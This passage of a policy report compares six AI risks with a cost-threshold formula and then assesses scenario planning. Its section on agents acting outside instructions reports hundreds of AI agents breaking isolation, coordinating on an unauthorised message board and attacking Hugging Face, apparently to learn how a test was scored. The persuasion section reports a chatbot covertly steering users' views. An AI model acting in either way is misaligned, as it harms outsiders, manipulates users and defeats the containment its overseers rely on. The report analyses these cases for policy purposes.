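This entry has enough published figures to put through the threshold formula, p > c/(rL), though several inputs still have to be guesses. Let *p* be the chance that AI is the main cause of the missing jobs. Suppose each missing job costs someone $40,000 a year, because many of the people affected find lower-paid work. The yearly loss *L* is then 1.5 million × $40,000 = $60 billion. The measure is a national training and hiring programme that costs $1 billion a year, about twice what RAISE US is starting with, and averts 5% of the loss. Its threshold is

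1/(0.05 × 60) = 33%

As in the scam case, the optimist assigns a probability of 20% and the pessimist 60%. The optimist rejects the programme and the pessimist accepts it, so the entry is stuck. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | Threshold | Optimist, at 20% | Pessimist, at 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | Rejects | Accepts |
| Programme averts 10% of the loss | 17% | Accepts | Accepts |
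| Programme averts 2% | 83% | Rejects | Rejects |
| Programme costs $500 million | 17% | Accepts | Accepts |
| Programme costs $2 billion | 67% | Rejects | Rejects |
| Each missing job costs $80,000 | 17% | Accepts | Accepts |
| Loss is $28 billion | 71% | Rejects | Rejects |

The $28 billion figure comes from *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), a white paper from the investment firm Apollo. Edlich and Slok compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025 and found that pay growth slowed after 2023 in the occupations where people use AI most. They found no detectable effect on employment. They call the figure a conservative lower bound. It also measures a different harm, since the pay losses were concentrated among the lowest earners. If they are right, a programme for office graduates would miss most of the people who are losing money.

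None of these changes is extreme, but each moves the entry from dispute to agreement, three in favour of the programme and three against it. The result depends on how much the programme saves per dollar spent if AI is to blame. Above $5, both sides accept the programme because the threshold drops below 20%. Below about $1.67, both reject it. The starting assumptions give $3, so the two sides disagree.

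The least certain number is the share of the loss that the programme would avert. With the other assumptions fixed, both sides accept the programme if it averts more than 8.3% and reject it if it averts less than 2.8%. A government would learn more about whether to fund the programme from a trial than from years of arguing about whether AI is to blame. RAISE US is starting in Arkansas, Connecticut, Maryland and Utah, and if those states offered places by lottery, they could compare people who got a place with those who didn't.

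The calculation may undervalue the programme, because it assumes no benefit if AI isn't the cause. Training may also help people who lost out because of high interest rates. If it saved $500 million a year whatever the cause, the net cost would halve and the threshold would fall to 17%, which is low enough for the optimist. This is roughly the reasoning behind *Five policy planks*. The entry therefore goes under "policy", but only for trials and other cheap measures until their results are in.

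### Chatbots and young users

Eight American states sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida did in June. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Tech Policy Press, 2026), the states allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it wasn't. They say the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and helped or failed to discourage people who were considering suicide or violence. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with states on policies for the whole industry.

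An optimist thinks that such cases are rare and that better safeguards will make them rarer. Some teenagers may also tell a chatbot something they would tell nobody else, and get sensible advice to seek help. A pessimist thinks that a company paid for its users' attention has the wrong incentives for a conversation with a distressed child.

Lawsuits are poor evidence of how common a harm is, because they record one side's allegations about the worst cases. OpenAI also faces more than a dozen private suits with the same limitation. In October 2025, the company estimated that about 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With about 800 million weekly users at the time, that was roughly 1.2 million people a week. The estimate covers all ages and doesn't show whether the chatbot made anyone better or worse, but at that scale a modest improvement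 in how it responds could matter to many people.

OpenAI controls those responses, so it is in the best position to prevent the harm. Parents can help by using the controls and asking what their children talk to it about, but a teenager can get around most controls with a friend's phone. This risk therefore needs both policy and public communication, mainly rules on age protections and crisis responses, with advice to parents covering some of what the rules miss. A 2025 California law requires companies that offer companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. At least every three hours, the companies must also remind users they know to be minors to take a break and that they are talking to a machine.

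Some readers would leave out new regulation. ITIF wanted no new policy on AI companions, and the states are suing under existing laws, which might be enough. If the states win and companies improve their products as a result, a new law would have less harm to prevent. Others would object to strict age checks because a company can't identify children without also checking adults, which is partly a disagreement about how much privacy matters. Independent figures on how often the safeguards fail would settle more than further complaints would.

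### Political persuasion

Two results from 2026 seem to conflict. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, by Hackenburg and colleagues, found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. But *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, by Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, describes an experiment with 3,160 people in which a chatbot with a hidden agenda argued against users' views on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. After eight weeks, opinion had moved by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 after a single conversation in which the chatbot argued openly.

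The optimist concludes that secret manipulation is hard and that open persuasion is a normal part of politics. Rival campaigns can use the same tools, so some of their effects should cancel out. The pessimist answers that a company secretly steering its own chatbot has no rival inside the conversation. The one-point effect may also be an underestimate, since the chatbot could argue only when the subject arose. The result doesn't show whether hidden persuasion is weak or whether people received little of it.

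Even a small effect could matter in a close election. If such a chatbot reached 40% of voters and moved their opinion of a policy by 1 point on average, overall opinion of that policy would shift by 0.4 points, though most people don't choose a party based on one policy.

No measure fits this risk well. A warning wouldn't do much, because people in the open conversation changed their minds even though the chatbot was plainly trying to persuade them. Gallegos and colleagues similarly reported in 2025 that labelling policy messages as AI-written didn't make them less persuasive. A ban on political persuasion by chatbots would restrict speech that is legal for a canvasser. Requiring companies to disclose any political instructions they give their chatbots would be much less burdensome, and many optimists might accept it. But this rule would target hidden persuasion, which had about a twentieth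 of the effect of open persuasion.

This risk is classed as "neither" for now, the least certain of the six classifications. A reader who cares more about who controls the chatbot than about the size of the effect would choose policy and start with disclosure. The classification should change if a trial in which the chatbot raises politics unprompted, week after week, finds a much larger effect.

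In a map that lists each harm once, the donations result belongs mainly under scams. An AI that is better than professionals at getting people to give money is a concern for a ministry mapping fraud, whether or not it can change the result of an election.

### Help with biological weapons

Here the pessimist fears that AI will let someone without training make a dangerous virus, while the optimist thinks that laboratory skill is the main obstacle and that reading a chatbot's answers doesn't provide it. Hong and colleagues tested this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. One group could use the AI models available in mid-2025, and the other had only the internet. About 5.2% of the AI group completed the core set of tasks, against 6.6% of the internet group, and the difference was not significant.

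That supports the optimist, but less than it first seems. Those percentages come to about nine people out of 153, and with so few successes the trial could easily have missed a real effect. When the researchers pooled the individual tasks, their best estimate was that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6. AI has also improved a great deal since the summer of 2025. The trial tested novices, so it didn't measure how much AI would help a trained biologist.

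For newer models, the public evidence is largely developers' judgements about their own products. Anthropic has a lower risk threshold for help with known kinds of chemical and biological weapons and a higher one for help with novel kinds. In September 2026 it was treating Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached the lower threshold. In November it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher one. Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), but doubted that this kind of testing would catch a sudden jump in ability beforehand.

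This risk belongs in the policy class. AI developers can prevent some of the harm, and so can firms that sell made-to-order DNA or rent out laboratory equipment, by checking their customers. Members of the public have no way to prevent it, and a campaign about the danger might give someone the idea of causing it.

This holds even if the two sides disagree about AI. Suppose, using invented figures, that a pandemic would cost $10 trillion, and that customer checks would cost $100 million a year and avert 10% of the expected loss. The checks would then be worth their cost if the chance of a pandemic were above 0.01% (1 in 10,000) a year, so even someone who finds the scenario far-fetched might accept them. They also work against attackers who never use AI.

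The trial matters much more for stricter measures, such as limits on releasing powerful models for anyone to download. Repeating it with current models could change many people's minds about those measures. Some readers would add public communication, since advice about symptoms could slow an outbreak. Preparing that advice would be sensible, but health agencies need it for natural outbreaks anyway.

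### Agents that act outside their instructions

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test in July 2026. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, published in August, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Their main aim seemed to be learning how the scoring worked.

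An optimist would say that the agents were trying to do well in a hacking test that went wrong, and that OpenAI can isolate the next one better. A pessimist would worry more about the number of agents, because a safeguard designed for one misbehaving system may fail against hundreds that cooperate. A pessimist would also worry that the next target might be a hospital. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that OpenAI said it could have reacted sooner to prevent the hack, and that this and other breaches prompted renewed calls for curbs on AI.

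Hugging Face suffered the break-in even though it wasn't running the test, which is a clear example of an externality. Only the developer could have prevented it at the source, and there is no useful advice to give the public. The risk therefore belongs under policy, starting with mandatory incident reports and outside checks on how developers contain their agents. The story impressed the focus groups that heard it, but using it to win support for a law is part of the policy response.

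An incident has already happened, so anyone would estimate a fairly high probability of another one like it. The sides disagree mainly about how much worse a future incident could be. Incident reports are a small enough burden to be worthwhile for an incident the size of the July break-in, while licensing developers would probably make sense only if much larger losses are likely.

Someone who trusts the courts might leave the matter to liability. California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, and a large award would give every developer a reason to be careful. Liability works less well when the loss is more than the company could pay. If a year of mandatory reports described only trivial incidents, lighter rules would be enough. Another attack on an outsider would strengthen the case for requiring developers to prove that their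 safeguards work before running such tests.

### How the six compare

Three of the risks need policy alone, two need both policy and communication, and one needs neither for now. These cases aren't a representative sample, so the proportions don't apply to AI risks in general. None of the risks needs communication alone, because in each case somebody other than the public controls the cause. The Delphi panel's low ratings for the public's responsibility fit this. The scam messages come closest to needing only communication, because a customer can stop the loss with a phone call.

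Three entries each depend heavily on one disputed estimate. The jobs entry depends on how much of the loss a programme would avert, and the persuasion entry depends on how strong hidden persuasion would be if people were exposed to more of it. For cryptography, only the reassurance is at stake, and it depends on an official judgement that outsiders can't check. The other three classes are less dependent on disputed estimates, since each includes at least one cheap measure that makes sense on either side's view.

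The size of the disagreement about a risk did not reliably predict its class. Optimists and pessimists disagree widely about biological weapons, but customer checks are easy to justify because the possible loss is so large. On jobs, a threefold difference in probability was enough to block a programme, and a small change in the programme's cost could have unblocked it.

| Risk | Main dispute | Who can prevent the harm | Class | What would change it |
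|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaknesses in cryptography | How soon someone hostile finds them | System operators and software makers | Both | An attack that criminals can use; a flaw in the new standards |
| White-collar job losses | Whether AI is the main cause | Employers and governments | Policy, starting with trials | A hiring recovery when interest rates fall; trial results |
| Chatbots harming young users | How common the harm is, and whether existing law is enough | Developers, with some help from parents | Both | Court rulings; independent data on safeguards |
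| Political persuasion | Whether hidden persuasion is weak or people got too little of it | Companies that run chatbots | Neither for now | A larger effect when the chatbot raises politics itself |
| Help with biological weapons | How much AI helps | Developers, DNA suppliers and laboratories | Policy | Better outbreak advice, which would add communication; a new trial would affect only how strict the policy is |
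| Agents acting outside instructions | How much worse the next incident could be | Developers | Policy | A year of trivial incident reports, or another attack on an outsider |

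## Do scenario maps lead to better decisions?

Governments already use AI scenarios, but it is much harder to show that the scenarios help. In spring 2025, Canada's Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, co-hosted a full-day exercise for people from government, universities and business. *AI National Security Scenarios*, from the Canadian think tank CIGI, reports on the exercise. Britain's new GO-Science scenarios are meant for departments across government. Officials evidently find scenarios worth their time, but even a good workshop may not change the laws a ministry passes.

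Experiments give modest support to scenario planning in general. In 1993 Paul Schoemaker reported that business students who had worked through several scenarios gave wider ranges for uncertain quantities, which corrects a common tendency to be too sure. Philip Meissner and Torsten Wulf found in 2013 that scenario planning made people's choices depend less on how the problem was worded. Neither experiment tracked the outcomes of real policies.

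Outcomes are an unreliable test of whether maps improve decisions. The payment hold could be a sensible precaution and still look wasteful if the banks' filters happened to work. A fairer trial would give two groups of officials the same evidence on a dozen risks, but give only one group a map. Reviewers who didn't know which group had the map would then compare the measures each group chose and its reasons.

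### Can anyone write a story in which the policy works?

In October 2025 the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, proposed a test for individual policies called *scenario scrutiny*. Whoever proposes a policy writes a plausible scenario in which the policy makes the world better. At each step, the writer asks what happens next and whether anyone in the story passes up an action that would serve their own interests.

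Some proposals fail quickly when tested against a scenario. People who call for "democratic" development of AGI may find that they can't say who would do what. Retraining does little in a scenario where AI does all the office work and soon learns the manual work too, although it made sense after earlier waves of automation.

Writing a scenario also changed the group's own policy priorities. In the scenario, the United States and China agree to pause AI development. While writing it, the group noticed that much of the technology for checking compliance didn't exist yet, so it added a crash programme earlier in the story to develop that technology. Only the group's own account supports the claim that this changed its priorities.

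The ministry can try the test on the payment hold, which covers only large first payments, by asking what would happen next. A criminal who knows the rule could ask the victim to send $5 first, "to check that it works", and the rest an hour later. The hold wouldn't apply to the larger payment because it would no longer be the first. If enough criminals did this, the hold might avert only 5% of the extra losses instead of 30%. Its action threshold would then be 50/(0.05 × 500) = 200%, which is impossible to reach because a probability can't exceed 100%. The ministry could close the gap by covering every large payment to an account that the customer added within the past week, but this would delay more honest payments.

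The AI Futures Project's most pointed example is liability law. In its scenario, set in 2027, a fictional American company called OpenBrain is using an AI system, Agent-4, to speed up its research fiftyfold. OpenBrain isn't sure that Agent-4 shares its goals, and a Chinese competitor is two months behind. If OpenBrain keeps using Agent-4, it may lose control of the system, and if it shuts Agent-4 down, it gives up its lead. A liability law may have prevented some risky product launches earlier, but it doesn't resolve this dilemma.

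A supporter of liability can object that the result depends on the scenario, because if the main danger is criminals misusing AI, the courts will still be there afterwards to make developers pay. The AI Futures Project accepts this and says the two sides can then argue about which scenario is more likely. It also accepts that a policy may be worth having even if it solves only part of the problem. In that case, it suggests finding a scenario where the policy matters, then asking how likely that scenario is and how far the writer had to depart from the expected course of events to reach it.

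The objection is right, and it is a reason to run the test on several scenarios. In terms of the action threshold, liability averts almost none of the loss in the race scenario but perhaps much of it in the misuse scenario.

The test also sets only a minimum standard. The AI Futures Project compares it to asking a construction firm for a blueprint, which rules out unrealistic bids but doesn't show which of the others should get the contract. The story doesn't show which of its details matter, either.

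One reader of the proposal thought that the question about interests doesn't work for leaders who act on ego or whim. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, replied that a plan may rely on someone behaving irrationally if its author argues that they will. Another reader pointed out that every scenario rests on unstated assumptions about who has the authority to decide and who will obey. A story about the payment hold, for example, assumes that the ministry can give orders to foreign payment apps.

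In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group calls it a recommendation, not a prediction. Semafor reported criticism from people who want faster AI development, and on a Lawfare podcast Kokotajlo discussed having already changed the estimate of how likely governments are to adopt the plan. A scenario can show that a plan would work if governments adopted it, and still not make them more likely to adopt it.

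### Two attempts to match scenarios with responses

Two studies by largely the same team come closer to a repeatable method. The first, *Envisioning Stakeholder-Action Pairs to Mitigate Negative Impacts of AI* (Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, 2025), asked members of the public who should do what about ten harms from AI in the news media, such as misinformation, job losses and addiction. Forty Americans read short scenarios written by GPT-4 and set five years ahead, and each suggested twelve pairs of an actor and an action. The researchers merged these into 228 pairs, such as "schools should teach digital literacy". Another 86 people then rated how much they agreed with a selection of the pairs and how much priority each should get.

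The second group supported most of the suggestions. Average agreement was 5.65 out of 7, and 48% of the priority ratings were "high". Fact checking was rated highest, while bans and strict limits on AI were consistently rated near the bottom. Government was the most common actor in the suggestions, at 27%, but it accounted for only 10% of the five top-priority actions for each harm, compared with 36% for news publishers.

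These results are weaker evidence about regulation than they seem. People can agree that "news publishers should check their facts" without wanting a law that requires it. Participants also rated the measures without seeing prices, which makes it easier to support 228 of them. The sample wasn't representative, and no policymaker tested the one-page fact sheets that the researchers produced from the results.

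The study's design also favoured policy. An expert on the team replaced three of the ten highest-scoring harms with others that policy seemed more likely to help with. The team then removed suggestions that policy couldn't deliver, such as families stepping in when a relative becomes addicted to AI-generated content. That is reasonable in a study of policy options, but a ministry that wants to know which harms need something other than policy would have to put those suggestions back.

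The second study, Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2026), in *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions*, combined such actions into packages. The 31 actions against political manipulation alone make 2³¹ possible packages, or just over two billion, so the researchers used a *genetic algorithm*. It starts with random packages, scores them, combines the better ones, makes a few random changes, and repeats until the scores stop improving. The score is

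α × (harm reduction) − β × (cost) + γ × (public approval)

where α, β and γ are weights that the user chooses. To estimate harm reduction, one AI model rewrote each scenario as if the package were in force, and another judged how severe and widespread the harm was before and after. The four researchers rated the costs themselves, and the approval ratings came from the first study. The table gives averages over three harms: political manipulation, unemployment and sensationalism.

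| What the score counts | Actions in the package | Fall in severity, on a 1–5 scale |
|---|---|---|
| Harm only | 11 | 1.76 |
| Harm and approval | 7 | 1.73 |
| All three, mostly harm | 5 | 1.58 |
| Harm and cost | 3 | 1.67 |
| All three equally | 1 | 1.28 |

Three actions achieved about 95% of the reduction in perceived severity that eleven did, and a single action achieved 73%. A few good measures may be enough to prevent most of the harm. Alternatively, an AI model that rewrites a story to include a policy may tend to write that the policy helped, in which case almost any first action would produce a large reduction. The study can't separate these explanations because it measures how severe a fictional harm seems, and Barnett and colleagues are careful to call the result *perceived* harm reduction.

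The AI judge's severity ratings matched human ratings fairly well, with a correlation of 0.79 on 18 test scenarios, where 1 would be a perfect match. The people agreed with each other much less, with an agreement score of only 0.07 on an earlier, larger set, so the judge was matching an average of ratings that differed widely.

The formula has two gaps when used to sort risks. It adds up the costs of the actions in a package but averages their approval ratings, which favours small packages whenever cost is given weight. It also leaves out how likely the harm is, apart from discarding implausible stories. A near-certain harm and a remote one therefore get the same package if their stories seem equally bad, whereas the action threshold would treat them very differently.

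Repeated runs often produced different packages with similar scores, and two-thirds of the packages appeared only once. The researchers see this variety as a useful starting point for discussion and recommend that policymakers review everything the method suggests, though nobody has yet tried the method with policymakers. One run took a couple of days and cost $60 to $180, which is cheap compared with a trial.

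### Measures that do tolerably well in every scenario

Robert Lempert and colleagues at the American research organisation RAND developed *robust decision making* on the assumption that people may never agree on how likely each scenario is. Analysts look for a measure that does tolerably well in all the scenarios, rather than the best one for the most likely future. They test each measure in every scenario, find the conditions in which it fails, and try to improve it.

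Analysts often judge a measure by its *regret*, which is its cost in a scenario minus what the best available measure would have cost in that scenario. The table below uses the imaginary scam figures from earlier to show each option's total cost for one year in millions of dollars, including both the extra fraud losses and the spending on measures. The last row adds a new option, in which the ministry runs the campaign and spends $1 million preparing the hold. It then switches the hold on after three months if losses are rising, and off again three months later if the hold isn't working.

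| Measure | Defences keep up | Defences fall behind | Criminals get round the hold | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 500 | 500 | 131 |
| Campaign | 4 | 454 | 454 | 85 |
| Campaign and hold | 54 | 369 | 504 | 54 |
| Campaign, with hold ready | 5 | 391 | 468 | 22 |

In every column, the last option costs more than the cheapest one, but never by more than $22 million. It also appeals to both sides when the third scenario is left out. The optimist, who sees a 20% chance that defences fall behind, expects it to cost $82 million, compared with $94 million for the campaign alone. The pessimist, who sees a 60% chance, expects it to cost $237 million, compared with $243 million for the campaign with an immediate hold. They had disagreed about whether to impose the hold, and they can agree on this option without either of them changing their estimate of the probability. But like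 waiting for evidence, it works only for harms that give a usable warning.

The answer also depends on which scenarios are in the table. Suppose someone adds a fourth in which the extra losses are $1.5 billion. The largest regret for the prepared hold rises to $90 million, while for the immediate hold it stays at $54 million, so the immediate hold becomes the better choice by this method. Anyone who wants a stricter measure can therefore justify it by inventing a bad enough scenario. The method doesn't need exact probabilities, but somebody still has to decide which scenarios are likely enough to include.

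### How long does a map stay right?

In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, Kokotajlo wrote "What 2026 Looks Like", a year-by-year story about AI. *Evaluating What 2026 Looks Like So Far* (2025) extracted 35 predictions for the first three years and graded them:

| Year | Predictions | Right | Partly right or unclear | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 9 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 10 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
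| 2024 | 16 | 7 | 4 | 5 |

The share that was fully right fell from 78% to 44% over the three years. The grader spent about an hour on the scores, relied mostly on intuition, and changed some of them after consulting Kokotajlo's colleague Eli Lifland. Even so, this is a good record for a story that was not meant to be right in every detail.

For a scenario map, it matters more which predictions were wrong than how accurate they were on average. The grader had the impression that specific technical claims held up better than claims about society. In an interview for *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (Collier, 2026), Kokotajlo pointed to correct predictions about AI assistants, agents and AI that writes notes to itself before answering. But his story also predicted that a flood of AI propaganda would split the internet into separate ideological camps, which he now thinks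 was probably wrong. A ministry that had used the story to sort risks in 2021 would have understood the technology unusually well but put too much effort into countering AI propaganda.

Some predictions are hard to grade even after their date has passed. Kokotajlo still isn't sure whether his prediction about propaganda came true, because the people who run networks of fake accounts don't publish their results.

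*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, contains more numerical predictions. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) estimated that measurable progress was about 65% as fast as predicted. For example, the best score on a well-known programming test in mid-2025 was 74.5%, compared with a predicted 85%. OpenAI's annualized revenue, however, reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Most of the predictions without numbers were on pace.

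The 65% is an average over categories, which the authors used because nearly half of the individual predictions were about computing power. Averaging over individual predictions gives 75%. Part of the shortfall also arose because the authors lowered their estimate of how much AI had been speeding up research at the start, as they explained to a critic at Second Thoughts.

*AI 2027 Tracker One Year of Predictions vs Reality* (2026), an outsider's tally, followed 53 predictions for a year. It rated 27 as confirmed, ahead or on track, 4 as behind, 13 as starting to emerge and 9 as too early to test. Several risks arrived early, although capabilities mostly arrived late. In the scenario, AI becomes an expert hacker in early 2027. About a year before that date, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown security flaws in software. If the ministry had used the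 65% figure to make every date on its map later, it would have been late for the risk that most affects banks.

Some entries in a scenario map become outdated within months. In July 2026, a map of AI's threat to encryption could correctly have stated that the known attacks affected no system in use. By 5 December that was false, and the right response had changed from monitoring the threat to speeding up the replacement. Forecasts can change just as quickly. Kokotajlo's median date for AI that can take over a leading company's programming moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in the first three months of 2026, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Forecasters at FutureSearch (2026) who had found *AI 2027* far-fetched in 2025 were revising their own forecasts a year later.

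Official scenario maps change more slowly. GO-Science built its first set of scenarios in 2023 and replaced it in 2026. The Centre for Future Generations had to revise its scenarios while still writing them.

### Keeping the entries current

The *AI 2027* tracker is a useful model for a scenario map. Each prediction has its own page with the original claim, the evidence for and against it, its status, the reasons for that status and what would change it. AI agents gather new evidence every week, and a person approves each change of status. The Centre for Future Generations similarly advises governments to pair scenario exercises with specific, quantified projections.

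A current entry for the scam messages might look like this:

| Part of the entry | What the ministry writes |
|---|---|
| Date | 1 December 2026 |
| Prediction | Yearly fraud losses reach $1 billion by the end of 2028: optimist 20%, pessimist 60% |
| Trigger | Over three months, banks stop a share of attempted fraud at least 5 percentage points lower than in the same months a year earlier |
| Action | Banks start the payment hold within two weeks |
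| Next review | 1 March 2027, or as soon as the trigger occurs |

"Three monthly falls in a row" is a weak trigger, because if the share rose or fell each month like a coin toss, a run of three falls would occur in more than half of all years. Requiring a minimum drop prevents many false alarms, and comparing the same months in each year allows for the Christmas rush. The trigger should also name the action to take, or the two sides will have the same argument again when the trigger is met.

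Some things should change less often than the map. Banks, for example, can't rebuild their payment systems every month to keep up with edits to it. The ministry could write the trigger into the rule, so that banks know in advance what will happen and when.

Scoring the predictions helps show whose judgement to trust next time. If losses don't reach $1 billion, the optimist's Brier score is 0.2² = 0.04 and the pessimist's is 0.6² = 0.36. If they do, the scores are 0.64 and 0.16. A single result is weak evidence of who forecasts better, because an event with a 20% chance happens one time in five, so the ministry would need to average the scores over many entries.

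Simple hit rates are less informative. The State of AI Report, a yearly review of the field, has publicly graded 69 of its forecasts as 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. Its hit rate is 48%, or 57% with half credit for the partial hits. Publishing the misses is admirable, but the percentage doesn't show how hard the predictions were, and forecasters can raise it by making safer predictions.

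### Who draws the map?

A map can also mislead by what it treats as possible. Oldenburg and Papyshev argue this in *The Stories We Govern By* (2025), which compares three well-known texts about AI. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute warns that superintelligent AI will probably destroy humanity, and wants a global "off switch". The investor Marc Andreessen expects technology to solve every material problem if governments don't interfere. The Distributed AI Research Institute, which studies present harms, expects AI to deepen inequality unless affected communities gain power over it.

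These texts agree on very little, but Oldenburg and Papyshev find that each presents the future as more or less fixed unless people adopt its author's remedy. They argue that such stories narrow what governments consider. For example, the 2023 American executive order set a threshold based on the computing power used to train a model, which uses size as a proxy for danger and does little to address how people use the model afterwards. Oldenburg and Papyshev prefer rules that governments adjust as they see the effects.

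The evidence that these stories influence policy is weak. The study examines one text from each group and acknowledges that it doesn't explain how the stories reach policymakers. Officials might have chosen a computing threshold because computing power is easy to measure. Still, part of the criticism clearly applies to scenario maps. The Distributed AI Research Institute insists that people can decline to build a harmful system. If every scenario on a map begins after companies have released the system, the map omits that option, however many opposing views it records.

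People who draw scenario maps also gain the attention of policymakers. Kokotajlo testified to a US Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026, less than three months after publishing *AI 2040*. The same small group has described the danger, graded its own description and recommended the response. It works in public and replies to critics, and an invitation to testify doesn't mean the senators agreed. But few organisations can spend a year writing a scenario, so those that can are likely to frame the discussion. A government could reduce this advantage by paying a second group with different views to draw its own map, then looking closely at the risks the two maps sort differently.

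Scenario mapping could also involve the public, because people who live with a technology notice things that specialists miss. In the 2025 study by Barnett and colleagues, participants gave responsibilities to schools and unions, which AI rules usually overlook. Only one suggestion called for technology companies to get users' consent before training personalisation algorithms on their data, but it became one of the highest priorities for the harm it addressed, with average agreement of 6.24 out of 7. Some questions, such as how long it is acceptable to hold a payment, also have no expert answer.

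The usual objection to participation is that it takes time and expertise. Participants' time can be cheap. At the published rates, paying the 126 participants in that study cost about $460 in total, not counting fees and the researchers' own work. Expertise is a bigger problem. Some participants wanted the government to punish news organisations for false stories, which could easily become censorship. In the simulation study, when the algorithm did not use the experts' cost ratings, 67% of its runs included at least one action that the experts considered legally or technically impossible.

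Barnett and colleagues suggest working in stages. Experts remove the impossible options, the algorithm proposes packages, experts estimate the costs, and the public votes. The order matters because whoever goes first can remove an option before anyone else sees it, and in the simulation a single expert's objection was enough to do so. One action removed this way was labelling AI-generated posts on social media, on the grounds that nobody can identify all of them. But China has required platforms to label such content since September 2025, and a labelling rule can be useful without catching every post.

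GO-Science commissioned research on how the public saw its first set of scenarios. That is worth doing, but people who see only finished scenarios can't easily add a missing one. For the scam messages, the ministry could start by asking a few dozen recent victims what happened and what would have stopped them from paying. Fraud specialists could then work out what each suggestion would cost and publish a reason for each one they reject.
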